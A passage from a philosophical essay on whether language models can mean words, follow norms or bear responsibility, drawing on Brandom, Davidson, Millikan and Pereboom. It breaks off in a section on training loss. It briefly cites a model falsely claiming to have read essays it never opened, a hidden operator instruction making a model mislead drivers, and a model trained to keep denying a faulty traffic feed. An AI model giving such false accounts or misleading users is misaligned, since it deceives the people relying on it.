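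Brandom holds that the norms of a language make a speaker free by making new things possible for her to do. Similarly, the rules of chess make it possible to sacrifice a queen, which no one could do just by pushing pieces of wood around. A speaker also has some freedom where the norms are vague or allow several remarks on the same occasion, but this looseness only allows more of the things that she could have done without the norms.

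Expressive freedom also changes the community. Suppose someone by the river becomes the first person there to write down a forecast of the spring flood. Others compare it with the flood marks on the church wall and begin to argue about how to forecast. After some years they have standards for a good forecast, and a girl who learns them can intend to make a better one than her teacher's. Brandom describes this process, in which new performances lead to new practices that allow further new performances, as the cultivation of individual and community together. He borrows Hegel's word for it, *Bildung*, which McDowell later used for upbringing. Brandom adds that speakers must continue to exercise expressive freedom to keep it.

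Brandom's political conclusion is that a community may be justified in constraining its members by its norms insofar as this gives them an expressive freedom they couldn't otherwise have. Constraint that doesn't serve their expressive freedom is illegitimate. He follows Hegel in rejecting the Enlightenment idea that institutions are justified by how well they satisfy wants that people have independently of their community. He admits that this standard doesn't settle how to trade one freedom against another. We also can't use it to design an ideal society, because nobody can list in advance what people will become able to say.

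People who keep inventing new things to say are also much harder to explain causally than people who repeat stock phrases. Brandom thinks this difference in convenience is large enough to plausibly treat as a difference in kind. But he doesn't regard it as an objective difference between speakers and other things, and he notes that objective processes can generate new types of behaviour too.

Expressive freedom does not fit easily with the rest of the paper. Adults can treat a baby as one of them from the day she is born and talk to her all day without enabling her to form the intention about the harvest fair. Other people decide whether what she eventually says is appropriate, but classifying her as one of them isn't enough to give her the ability to say it. So by the end of the paper, the more interesting kind of freedom depends partly on what the speaker can do.

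### Speakers who keep score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom gave less authority to the community as a whole and more attention to individual speakers, who keep track of one another's *commitments*, what their claims bind them to, and *entitlements*, their rights to make those claims. Brandom compares this to keeping score in a game. As he summarizes it in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, the significance of a remark lies in how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge as their own. A commitment gets its content from what counts as evidence for it, what else it commits the speaker to, and what it rules out.

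Reinikainen explains that when a scorekeeper attributes a commitment to someone, he treats that person as likely to repeat the claim and also as obliged to uphold it if somebody questions it. The ferryman treats his parrot only as likely to repeat what it said.

A short conversation shows how the score changes. It is a quarter past twelve, so the bridge is open again, but the notice is still up. A cyclist who knows nothing about the bridge has stopped to listen and keeps score.

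The adult begins by saying, "The bridge is closed." The cyclist takes him to be committed to this and to what follows from it, for instance that nobody can drive into town that way. She also takes him to be entitled to it, because speakers are normally entitled to such claims until somebody gives a reason for doubt. The neighbour has no new commitment yet, but he is now entitled to tell other people that the bridge is closed and, if they ask how he knows, to refer them to the adult.

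"But I've just seen the bus come over it," says the neighbour. He is now committed to the claim that the bus crossed and, since buses get no special treatment here, to the claim that the bridge is open. As an eyewitness, he is entitled to what he says about the bus. But the bridge can't be both open and closed, so nobody can be entitled to both men's claims about it. The adult is still committed to his claim, but the cyclist suspends his entitlement to it until he defends it. She also suspends the neighbour's entitlement to say that the bridge is open, because the adult's claim counts against it.

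The adult replies, "There's a notice on the barrier. I read it this morning." He is now also committed to a claim about the notice, and the cyclist takes him to be entitled to it because he read the notice himself. Since notices are usually right, this claim also gives him grounds for saying that the bridge is closed. The neighbour's commitments haven't changed. Both men now have evidence, and the cyclist can't yet tell which of them is entitled to his view of the bridge.

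Then the neighbour says, "The bridge-keeper told me they reopened it at noon and forgot the notice." He is committed to this too. His entitlement comes from the bridge-keeper, so he can refer any challenger to her. Her account also explains the notice, so the cyclist decides the neighbour is entitled to say the bridge is open. The adult is still committed to the bridge being closed but is no longer entitled to say so.

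"Then it was closed this morning, but it's open now," says the adult. He has withdrawn his claim about the present and kept the ones about the notice and the morning. He now shares the neighbour's commitment to the claim that the bridge is open, and he is entitled to it because the neighbour is. The neighbour's commitments and entitlements haven't changed, but he is now responsible for the adult's new claim as well as his own, since the adult may refer challengers to him.

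The parrot might produce the first of these remarks and, with luck, even the third. The last is much harder because the adult has to give up the claim he has lost the right to and keep the others.

The cyclist can also say that the adult *knew* at nine o'clock that the bridge was closed. In Brandom's account, she then attributes a commitment to him, attributes an entitlement to it, and takes on the same commitment herself. This is Brandom's version of the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. When the cyclist calls the belief true, she is endorsing it, not ascribing a further property to the adult.

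Brandom describes commitment and entitlement as analogous to obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that this can't be right, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. The conversation shows one difficulty, because after the neighbour reports what the bridge-keeper told him, the adult is committed to a claim he isn't entitled to. If commitments were obligations and entitlements were permissions, he would be obliged to do something he wasn't permitted to do. Brandom could reply that the adult is obliged to defend the claim or withdraw it, and that he is permitted to withdraw it. This reply keeps commitment normative but gives up the simple analogy.

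In Brandom's 1979 paper, the stranger becomes one of us when others translate him. In his 1994 book, a full speaker must also keep score on other people, as the adult does when he accepts the neighbour's report and changes his own view. Brandom begins the book by asking who "we" are, and answers that we are the ones who give and ask for reasons.

### Can a community be wrong about who belongs?

Suppose the river people decide that families from the far bank don't count. When a man from there shouts that the bridge is closed, they observe that such shouts tend to accompany floods, and they drive him off as they would a goose. In the 1979 paper, Brandom allows that a community may draw its boundaries inconveniently or arbitrarily, but denies that there is any objective fact it could get wrong. Slaveholding societies excluded people in this way, and it is hard to accept that they weren't mistaken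 about those people.

Brandom could reply that people who exclude others from their community rarely act as they claim to. Slaveholders gave slaves orders, listened to their excuses and punished their lies, which makes sense only towards someone who answers to norms. If a community's conduct counts for more than its declarations, slaveholders were already treating slaves as members in one respect while denying them the rights of members. In Brandom's 1994 terms, they attributed commitments to slaves but withheld entitlements. This reply shows that most excluders are inconsistent, but it doesn't apply to the river people, who really do treat the man like a goose.

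His neighbours on the far bank can still translate him, so he is free among them. They can also condemn the river people for excluding him, but by the 1979 standard their list of members is no more accurate than the river people's. The political test doesn't help much either, because it condemns constraint that doesn't serve the expressive freedom of the people under it, and the river people deny that he is one of the people whose expressive freedom matters.

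*Making It Explicit* offers a better answer, because scorekeepers can misjudge a speaker. Suppose the man notices that the river people contradict themselves about the floods, challenges them, and corrects his own claims when he hears a good objection. Then he does what speakers do, and they are mistaken if they treat his shouts as mere signs of high water. This answer means giving up the claim that a person's freedom consists only in how others treat him, which is worth doing because we can then say what the river people got wrong.

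### Can everyone be wrong together?

If whatever the community treats as correct is correct, it seems that the whole community can never be mistaken. That is fine for greetings, but everybody by a river may agree that the bridge is closed when it is open. In 1979 Brandom allowed for such mistakes by separating truth from appropriateness. He argued that if people had to speak truly to count as speakers of a language, they would have to be infallible, and nobody could learn it. But he also held that a community may depart from its past regularities at any time, for no reason. So if everyone began to call oranges "red", he would have to say that they were using the word in a new way, even if each of them had misjudged the colour.

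In 1994 Brandom stopped giving the community's verdict this special authority. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker thinks he is committed to from what, in her view, he is really committed to. If the adult says he will drive home over the old bridge, and the cyclist knows its planks are rotten, she can tell someone that he means to drive over rotten planks, though he wouldn't put it that way himself. She can make the same distinction about everyone by the river, and about her own opinions from last week. So no scorekeeper has to count a claim as correct just because someone, or even everyone, makes it.

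The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted whether this account of objectivity succeeds, and Brandom, in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, calls this doubt understandable. The account explains how people can sensibly say "We may all be wrong about this", but it doesn't provide a standpoint outside all the scorekeepers from which to decide who is right, and Brandom doesn't think there is one. People who disagree about a bridge can go and look at it, but that won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can question what the scorekeepers' own words mean.

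### Who treated the first speakers as speakers?

Treating the stranger as having given a warning involves more than reacting to him. The river people can do it well or badly, so they must already be bound by norms. If they are bound only because others treat them as bound, the same question arises about those others, and the explanation seems to require speakers before there were any.

Part of the answer is that people can treat one another as members without anyone having been a member first. A man standing alone at a ferry landing isn't in a queue, but once a woman stands behind him, they both are, without anyone else having put them in one. Speakers might acquire their status from each other in the same way.

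The comparison has a limit because the woman at the landing already understands taking turns. If she had merely drifted to a spot behind him, two people would be standing in a line, but they wouldn't be queuing. Similarly, creatures that only reacted to each other's noises wouldn't yet be treating each other as right or wrong. Brandom accepted this. In 1979 he argued that chains of practices, each depending on correct responses in another, are a problem for someone who wants to define them from outside but not for the participants. In 1994 he said that it is norms all the way down, and that someone who interprets a group as speakers is already keeping score on them. So he avoids both the regress of explicit rules and treating norms as mere regularities by starting with creatures who can already take one another to be right or wrong. Like Sellars, he doesn't derive norms from a world that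 has none.

### A candidate's makeup and the strain of translation

A river community that followed the 1979 view would judge a new candidate by how well its members could translate it, not by what it is made of or whether an engineer could predict its words. The record-changer is a poor member because it has only one thing to tell them, not because it is a machine. A candidate's makeup can still matter indirectly. If something inside it made it forget every question within a minute, it could not answer for what it had told them an hour ago, and it would be hard to translate.

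The driver who asks a language model about his route translates the reply without noticing. He can ask how long the bridge has been closed, or whether a detour would suit a van, and the answers usually make sense as answers. But he may get the reply that the bridge is closed while another driver, in a separate conversation, gets the reply that it is open, and neither conversation has a record of the other. The drivers then have to decide whether one speaker has contradicted itself or two speakers disagree. They could agree on how to count speakers and hold each one to what it says. On the 1979 view, the model's adjustable numbers and random draws would then be no objection to calling it free. If they keep chatting to the model but never hold it to anything, they are giving it much the same kind of membership as the record-changer, whatever they say about it.

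The candidate's past matters only in the same indirect way. On this view, two speakers are equally free if they are equally easy to translate and the community treats them alike, even if one learned about closed bridges from her father at the barrier and the other from a training run.

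## Whether it matters how the speaker came to exist

Many philosophers would reject Brandom's 1979 view that a speaker's past matters only when it makes her harder to translate. They hold that her sounds mean something, or that she deserves blame for them, only if she came to exist in the right way. Such a requirement is a *history condition*. Philosophers debating meaning usually worry that nothing in a speaker's past connects her with what she seems to be talking about. Those debating responsibility usually worry that somebody else arranged her past so that she would act as she does. Language models raise both worries, because they learned about things such as bridges from other people's sentences, and companies trained them for a purpose.

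### The ant, the list and the lightning

Suppose an ant crawls over the sand by the river and its track happens to spell "The bridge is closed". The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a similar case in the 1981 chapter *Brains in a vat*, in which an ant's track looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He thought most people would decide, on reflection, that the ant has not depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him and had no intention of depicting him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* states the principle behind this verdict as a causal constraint, which says that a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection.

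Nothing in the ant's past connects the track with Churchill, and the ant has nothing resembling an intention to depict anyone. So the example can't show which matters, the ant's history or its inner workings. Two other imaginary cases from the same decade separate these factors.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asked whether a thing that behaves intelligently must be intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length and store them in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would discuss the bridge as sensibly as the adult does, whatever anyone asked, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

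The fault here lies in the machine's present inner workings, since the machine would be no more stupid if a lightning strike had written the same list on the same disk. Block concluded that two systems could be exactly alike in what they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the problem is in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its processes. This argument has some merit. The programmers finished the list before today, so the machine can only guess whether the bridge is closed now, and a few questions about the weather would reveal this. But Block could connect a camera and lengthen the list to cover everything the camera might show.

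Language models can't work the way this machine does, though people sometimes compare the two, because they can't store a separate reply for every possible series of remarks. If a questioner has only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, she can make a series of twenty in 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A network with a few trillion adjustable numbers must therefore compute most of its replies, though this doesn't show that it is intelligent.

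Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987) imagines a speaker with a person's inner workings but without that person's history. Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical duplicate. This *Swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English and carries on writing his articles. Nobody notices a difference, but Davidson held that Swampman couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them. Nor could it mean anything by "house", because it hadn't learned the sound in circumstances that would give it a meaning. Swampman's inner workings are the same as Davidson's were, so anything wrong with its speech must be due to its history.

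Part of this verdict is clearly right. If lightning had duplicated the adult at the bridge, the duplicate would say that the bridge was closed without ever having read the notice. It would say so even if the bridge had been open all week, so it would not know that the bridge was closed. It is less clear that the duplicate would have said nothing. When the neighbour asks about the lamp, the duplicate looks and says "red", and it would have said "green" if the lamp had been green. Davidson could allow that it will acquire meanings as it deals with lamps and people. But then it may need only an afternoon to acquire the necessary history, and its neighbours will have understood it without difficulty before then.

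### What selection explains

Ruth Millikan had imagined an accidental double of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She too denied that it would have beliefs or intentions, but not because of what it had failed to learn. On her account, it would also have no heart or liver. A heart is an organ that exists because its predecessors pumped blood, so a diseased heart that can't pump is still a heart, though a defective one. The double's organ has no predecessors, so it isn't a heart even though it pumps blood.

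*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains that Millikan treats words similarly. People keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it does something for both speakers and hearers. Speakers by the river go on saying "The bridge is closed" because often enough it gives hearers a true belief about the bridge, and both sides benefit. The sentence keeps that function even when a liar uses it or nobody listens. A particular utterance gets its meaning from its descent from earlier ones and needs no accompanying thought in the speaker's mind.

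History supplies the standard that Kripke's sceptic couldn't find in a speaker's dispositions, so Millikan can call a response a mistake when it departs from what selection favoured. But it is often unclear what selection favoured. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, report an objection Jerry Fodor made in 1990. If flies were the only small, dark, flying things around a frog's ancestors, those ancestors did equally well by catching flies and by catching small, dark, flying things. The history of selection fits both descriptions, just as a record of sums fits both "plus" and "quus".

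Many people also find Millikan's verdict on the double hard to accept. A surgeon who needed a heart for a patient would gladly use the double's, whether or not philosophers called it a heart. Millikan can answer that she is describing a biological kind, not how people use the word "heart". But the surgeon would also know what counted as a fault in the organ, because he would judge it by the standard for other hearts. The river people can likewise judge the duplicate's first sentence by the standard of English, whose history is that of the language and not of the speaker. If the duplicate calls the red lamp green, they can tell it that it has made a mistake in English, as the father tells his daughter, even though neither the duplicate nor the daughter has much of a history with the word yet.

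### Borrowed words

Grindrod makes this dependence on an existing language central to his account of language models. He separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a model's inner states represent things in the world, as a thought about the bridge does, and whether the model uses words meaningfully. He thinks that learning to predict text, the first stage of training, gives us no good reason to believe that a model's inner states represent the world. Suppose developers trained a model on text in an elaborate artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing. It would presumably learn to predict that text just as well, so predicting text is not by itself a task that concerns the world.

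Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggested in 2023 that the second stage of training could determine whether a model represents anything, for instance when people rate answers for truth. Grindrod replies that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to determine this, since most of a model's impressive skill comes from the first stage. This is not a strong reply, because a selection account depends on what a process selected for, and a brief process can select for something that a longer one did not.

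Grindrod's answer to the second question is more favorable to language models. A model learns from text in which people used words for their purposes. Those purposes partly explain where a word appears, so a model that becomes sensitive to the pattern becomes indirectly sensitive to the purposes. When the model then produces "closed", the word's function is part of the explanation. The function doesn't help explain the ant's track, and it hardly helps explain the output of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one. Grindrod grants that the function enters the explanation differently for a model than for a person.

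Grindrod reaches a similar result from Gareth Evans's account of names (1982). Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing and can add to what people say about it, from its *consumers*, who rely on that information when they use the name. The bridge-keeper is a producer for the name of her bridge. A driver who has only heard of the bridge is a consumer, but he still refers to it by name, as people today refer to Aristotle. Grindrod thinks that models are always consumers and never producers. That is true of a model that has only text, but it looks too strict for one connected to a camera on the bridge.

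Putnam would have been less generous. In the chapter with the ant, he considered a machine that can hold a conversation but can't sense or act. He denied that it refers to apples, because it would go on talking about them in the same way if apples no longer existed. Yet a historian who has spent her life in a library would also go on writing about a remote village for some time after a flood destroyed it, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never referred to it. She could find out about the flood and correct herself, as a model can if its developers give it the news. So Putnam's test has more to do with whether a speaker learns of changes in the world than with whether her words ever referred to it.

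Anyone who thinks that training supplies the right history has to accept the odd consequence that two identical models can differ in whether their words mean anything. Engineers often copy a model's adjustable numbers from one computer to another. The copy descends from the trained original, so a selection account treats its words the same way. If a faulty device happened to write exactly the same numbers on an empty disk, the resulting model would give the same answers, but on this account its words would mean nothing. A driver could not find out by testing the two machines which of them had told him something about the bridge.

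### Meaning without intentions

Grindrod allows that a speaker might have to *intend* to use a word in its usual sense. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject this idea. They start from three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if it comes from intentions to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Sceptics reject the first claim and enthusiasts reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is false of people.

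Suppose a contestant in a quiz wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue makes her say "rats". She didn't intend to use that word, but she has still said something false rather than meaningless, and she loses the point. In another example, a doctor means to text his child a reminder not to forget the test at four, but sends it to the nurse. A nurse who then carries out a test has followed the doctor's words, though not his intention. If meaning required the right intention, much human speech would be meaningless.

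Their own condition is partly historical. English has two words "racket" with separate origins, one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. On their account, a speaker utters the second if the item she selects from her mental store of words goes back, through other speakers, to that word's origin. Wind that happens to make the sound of "Spain" has not uttered a word, because it has selected nothing. They argue that a language model does utter words, because training on people's text leaves it with distinct inner patterns for the two words "racket", and these help determine what it produces next. The condition also depends on inner workings, since a system with the right ancestry but no such patterns would fail it. A Swampman has the patterns without the ancestry, so it would seem to fail too, at least until it picked up some words from other people.

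New words are a harder test for any account that relies on descent. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him, and it came up with "Marion Starlight", a pamphleteer who took part in the Terror and went to the guillotine. They argued in 2024 that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and that it can do so only if the model intended it to. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who writes the same description while trying to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, whose story he has misremembered. They think the text would still be about Robespierre. If so, the new name refers to the person who fits the description, whomever the writer had in mind. Readers who think the friend's text is about Barras will find this example less convincing than the slip in the quiz.

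Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot with a chess program. We treat a chess program's output as moves in chess, although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. Programmers gave chess programs the rules, whereas nobody wrote down the conventions of English for a chatbot, and Stone and Stojnić say themselves that engineers don't design the content of its output. The comparison holds despite this difference, because a program that had learned the rules from records of games would still make chess moves when someone played against it. Their claim is modest, and they leave open whether the model *means* that the bridge is closed. Their low standard still lets us call a model's statement false, as they do with ChatGPT's assurance to a writer in 2025 that it had read "every word" of essays it had not opened.

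### Theories made to measure for people

Cappelen and Dever think the usual conditions on a speaker's history are suspect because philosophers drew them from a single kind of speaker. In 2021 they agreed with Putnam, Kripke and Millikan that what a thing's states are about depends largely on its relations to its surroundings and its past, so examining the inside of a network is not enough to find out what its states mean. But the existing theories of those relations mention baptisms, parents and natural selection, which are features of human life that other speakers might lack. Their example is a program that scores people's credit. Nobody ever held a ceremony to attach its output to the property of being a bad risk, and a theory that required one would mostly describe how people come to mean things, rather than meaning in general.

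Cappelen and Dever's remedy is to keep the general shape of each theory and remove what applies only to people. Where Millikan speaks of what selection favoured, for instance, we might look at what the designers intended a system to do, at whatever helps the system itself to persist, or at the goals of the people and the system together. These could give different answers, and Cappelen and Dever don't choose between them here. Their general guide is to prefer the theory on which we, the interpreters, know most. This would at least exclude the creaking tree, since nobody learns much about the bridge from it. But people also learn plenty from a water gauge, and it doesn't tell them anything in the sense in which the adult does. So the guide seems better for choosing among interpretations of a speaker than for deciding whether something is a speaker.

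Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. A common objection is that any meaning in a model derives from us, while ours is original. They reply that most people's thoughts about quarks derive from other people too. Alex, for example, can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned the words from a community that already used them. Even her visual experience represents things as it does because of an evolutionary past she had no part in. If derived content disqualified a model from having beliefs, it would disqualify Alex as well.

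This reply answers the objection, since meaning can come from elsewhere without being defective, but it doesn't establish that the model has any beliefs. Stone and Stojnić complain that the book never explains what it would be for ChatGPT to intend to communicate, and a theory of where content comes from can't explain that.

### Agents made to do what they do

In the debate about responsibility, the troubling agents have perfectly meaningful thoughts, but somebody else has made sure what they will decide. Pereboom, who doubts that people have the free will that would make them deserve blame, published an argument from four such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2014. In each case a man called Plum kills a man called White for his own advantage. Plum acts on desires that he endorses, and he can weigh reasons, including moral ones. In the later version the cases run as follows:

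1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning selfish enough that he is certain to decide to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, so that his reasoning is often selfish. In his circumstances, this makes the decision certain.
3. Plum's family and community gave him the same habits of reasoning through a strict upbringing, before he was old enough to resist.
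4. Plum grew up in an ordinary way in a deterministic world, and his ordinary past makes the decision certain.

Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He finds no difference between each case and the next that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that if determinism is true, neither is anyone else. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the four cases is that causes beyond his control determine what he does.

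Alfred Mele's argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), needs only one act of design. A goddess, Diana, lives in a deterministic world and knows its state and all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. We can suppose that she wants the neighbour to turn his car round at the bridge. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, and places it in a woman called Mary, having worked out that it will grow into a man who tells the neighbour, after careful thought, that the bridge is closed. The man, Ernie, has an ordinary childhood and excellent self-control. Nobody interferes with him again. The argument is then short:

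1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is neither free nor responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way an ordinary zygote does in a deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world is free or responsible.

Mele doesn't commit himself to the conclusion. He thinks compatibilists owe it an answer.

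### Present structure, or the right past

Harry Frankfurt wrote in 1975 that how a person came to have her desires, and to identify with them, doesn't affect whether she is responsible. In his view, a person acts freely when she acts on a desire that she wants to act on, and so identifies with what moves her. An addict meets this condition if he wholeheartedly embraces his craving, but not if he hates it. Frankfurt later accepted the consequence that if a manipulator gave someone a complete new character, that person would be responsible for what she then did because of it. His reason was that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

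Frankfurt's view is hard to accept when the change is sudden. Suppose neuroscientists replace the adult's honesty overnight with a wholehearted love of deceiving motorists, and the next morning he sends the neighbour on a pointless detour. Frankfurt has to say that he is as blameworthy as someone who developed such a character over forty years, but most of us would rather blame the neuroscientists.

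John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza agreed with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism, but in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) they added a history condition. An agent is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons well enough. The mechanism must also be the agent's *own*, which it becomes when she takes responsibility for it. She does this by coming to see, from evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. Children do this gradually, as people thank them and tell them off. The altered adult has never taken responsibility for the mechanism that the neuroscientists installed, so he isn't responsible for the detour.

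Their condition gives the more natural verdict on the altered adult, but Ernie meets it. He grew up among people who praised and blamed him, and he took responsibility for his deliberation in the ordinary way, even though Diana foresaw that he would. Someone who is sure that Ernie isn't responsible will find the condition too weak. The condition also implies that a Swampman who had just stepped out of the swamp would not be responsible for anything, however deeply he seemed to regret his predecessor's misdeeds, because he would not yet have taken responsibility for how he deliberates.

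### Whether design adds anything to causation

Suppose that, in the next village, a zygote with the same constitution as Ernie's forms in the usual way, and that the resulting man lives the same life and gives a neighbour the same warning. He and Ernie weigh the same considerations in the same way. The only difference is that thirty years ago somebody wanted Ernie to give his warning. It is hard to see how her wanting this could make Ernie less free than his double, since it makes no difference to anything he can notice, consider or do.

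Compatibilists can use this comparison to reject Mele's first premise. If the ordinary man is responsible, and design makes no relevant difference, then Ernie is responsible too. Michael McKenna argued in 2008 that we can also read Pereboom's cases this way, starting from the ordinary Plum, who isn't obviously free of blame, and working back to the man with the button in his brain. Pereboom can reply that we are surer of our verdict on the man with the button than on the ordinary Plum. Neither side has a neutral way to decide which verdict to start from, so the argument is most persuasive to people who already doubted that determined agents are responsible.

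Both arguments depend on the claim that being designed makes no relevant difference to responsibility, so neither shows that design as such takes responsibility away. Someone who accepts Pereboom's conclusion has no special reason to excuse designed agents, because on his view ordinary people don't deserve blame either. The arguments also don't help someone who wants to blame people but not machines, because that person has to hold that design does make a relevant difference.

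Continuing control is the strongest candidate for a relevant difference. Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that causes in general don't control us, because controlling something requires being able to drive it into whichever of its possible states one wants. A pilot controls a model aeroplane in this sense, but gravity doesn't. The neuroscientists with the button have this control over Plum, or something close to it. Diana had a great deal of foresight, but she never intervenes again, so she has no such control over Ernie now. This helps explain why the button case seems so much worse than Mele's, even though determinism holds in both.

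### Designed models

Training resembles Pereboom's second and third cases, because developers give a model its tendencies before it answers anyone, and the model has no chance to refuse. But developers aim for general tendencies, such as being polite to drivers, and rarely foresee a particular sentence, so most of what a model says is planned much less closely than Ernie's one warning.

Continuing control is a more serious matter. Developers can change a model's numbers overnight, and a business that runs the model can add a hidden instruction to tell every driver that the bridge is closed, perhaps because the business owns the ferry. This is much closer to the button case, and we would blame the business. But it doesn't show that the model bears no responsibility for its other replies. Nor does the business's guilt automatically reduce anyone else's. A father who brings up his son to cheat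 ferry passengers deserves blame, but if the grown son cheats them, he usually deserves some too.

A model's purpose doesn't settle whether it is responsible either. Parents may have a child because they want someone to take over the ferry, and she can still be responsible for how she runs it. Purpose counts against responsibility when it leaves the agent unable to respond to certain reasons. Suppose a company trains its model never to say that the traffic feed is wrong, in order to protect a contract with the feed's supplier. A driver tells the model that he is standing on the open bridge, and it keeps answering that the bridge is closed. The model's history explains this defect and might lead us to look for it. But the defect is in the model now, and testers who knew nothing about the contract could find it by asking the right questions.

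Fischer and Ravizza's condition is harder to test. A model may write "I accept responsibility for my mistakes" because training made that sentence probable. On their view, this would count as taking responsibility only if the model had come to see itself as an agent based on evidence about its effects on people. Frankfurt would ask whether the model has desires and whether it endorses any of them, regardless of how it came to write the sentence.

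The table shows what each account requires of a speaker's past and what it implies for three speakers. The designed human is someone like Ernie, who grows up among other people. Davidson and Millikan stated their own views on chance duplicates, but many of the other entries are inferences from the accounts.

| Account | Origin it requires | Swampman, at first | Designed human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
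| Putnam, on reference | A causal connection between word and thing | Doesn't refer | Refers | Doesn't refer if it can neither perceive nor act |
| Davidson, on meaning | Learning words in dealings with things and people | Means nothing | Means what others mean | Doubtful if it learned only from text |
| Millikan, on meaning | Descent from uses that served a function | Means nothing | Means what others mean | Its words have meaning, on Grindrod's reading |
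| Stone and Stojnić, on words | A causal chain from each word's origin to the speaker's store of words | Has no words yet | Uses meaningful words | Uses meaningful words; whether it means them is open |
| Cappelen and Dever, on content | Suitable relations to surroundings and past, which needn't be human ones | Not settled | Has content | Has content |
| Block, on intelligence | None | Intelligent | Intelligent | Depends on how it processes information |
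| Frankfurt, on responsibility | None | Responsible, if it has desires that it endorses | Responsible | Responsible only if it has desires that it endorses |
| Fischer and Ravizza, on responsibility | Having taken responsibility for the way one deliberates | Not yet responsible | Responsible | Responsible only if it has done the same, on evidence |
| Pereboom, on deserving blame | Being the source of one's actions, with no outside causes determining them | Not responsible if determined | Not responsible | Not responsible if determined |

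## Whether training on text can teach norms, or only regularities

A language model had no father correcting it at the barrier, so any standard that applies to its words must come from its training or from the people who use it afterwards. The two-year-old's first "red" came under a rule because her father was trying to get her to respond in a certain pattern, and she later learned to correct herself by the same rule. Training might bring a model's words under a rule and also teach it to correct itself by that rule, or it might do only the first, or neither. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) considers the wider dispute over whether models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns, and traces it to deep disagreements about what language and thought are. So two people can agree about every step of a training run and still disagree about whether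 it taught the model any norms.

### What an algorithm can assemble, and what takes training

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom distinguished two ways of getting from some abilities to a new one. A pupil who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers can already do everything that long division requires. She needs only an algorithm, a list of instructions for doing these things in the right order. Other abilities take training. The two-year-old can see the lamp and copy noises, but no list of instructions would teach her to call red things red. Her father has to show her and correct her until she does it.

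Classical artificial intelligence took the first way, trying to build intelligent behaviour out of explicit rules. Brandom doubted that anyone could build conversation like this. He gave one reason in a 2018 interview, published as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle of Explosion* (Frápolli and Wischin 2019). Everyday reasoning is *non-monotonic*, which means that adding a premise can turn a good inference into a bad one. We may conclude from the notice on the barrier that the bridge is closed. If we learn that the workers forgot to remove the notice, we may no longer conclude this, but if we then learn that the river rose again at one o'clock, perhaps we may once more. There is no complete list of such exceptions, so a reasoner who first made sure that the notice wasn't a film prop, a joke or meant for another bridge would never finish. She has to be able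 to ignore these possibilities until one of them comes up. Brandom thought it very difficult to give a computer this ability, and he connected the difficulty with what computer scientists call the frame problem.

Perini-Santos and Barth, in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, argue that the frame problem also defeats Brandom's own project of spelling out our linguistic abilities as algorithms. His solution, they say, is learning by training, which brings him close to neural networks but makes his book's framework untenable.

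His doubts were about engineering. He told his interviewers that he saw no reason in principle why electronic computers couldn't be speakers, and he rejected John Searle's view that there can be no thinking without consciousness. He distinguished whether a computer could join our practices and use expressions we have made meaningful from whether computers that talked only to each other could give their messages a meaning without us. He thought the second question was much more demanding. He said computers were already second-class members of our community because we use them to extend our senses. He left open whether neural networks would cope with non-monotonic reasoning.

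They have turned out to handle much of it. If a driver tells a current chatbot about the notice, and then about the forgetful workers, it will normally drop the conclusion that the bridge is closed, though no programmer gave it a list of exceptions. So the technical doubt has weakened. But Brandom also requires speakers to keep separate track of commitments and entitlements, and he thinks there is a sharp line between practices with this structure and those without it. Handling the notice correctly doesn't show which side of that line a model is on.

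### The two training signals, with numbers

In the first stage of training, a network reads text and predicts each next token. Suppose it has read "The bridge is" and the next token is "closed". An automatic procedure computes a *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln(probability of the actual next token)

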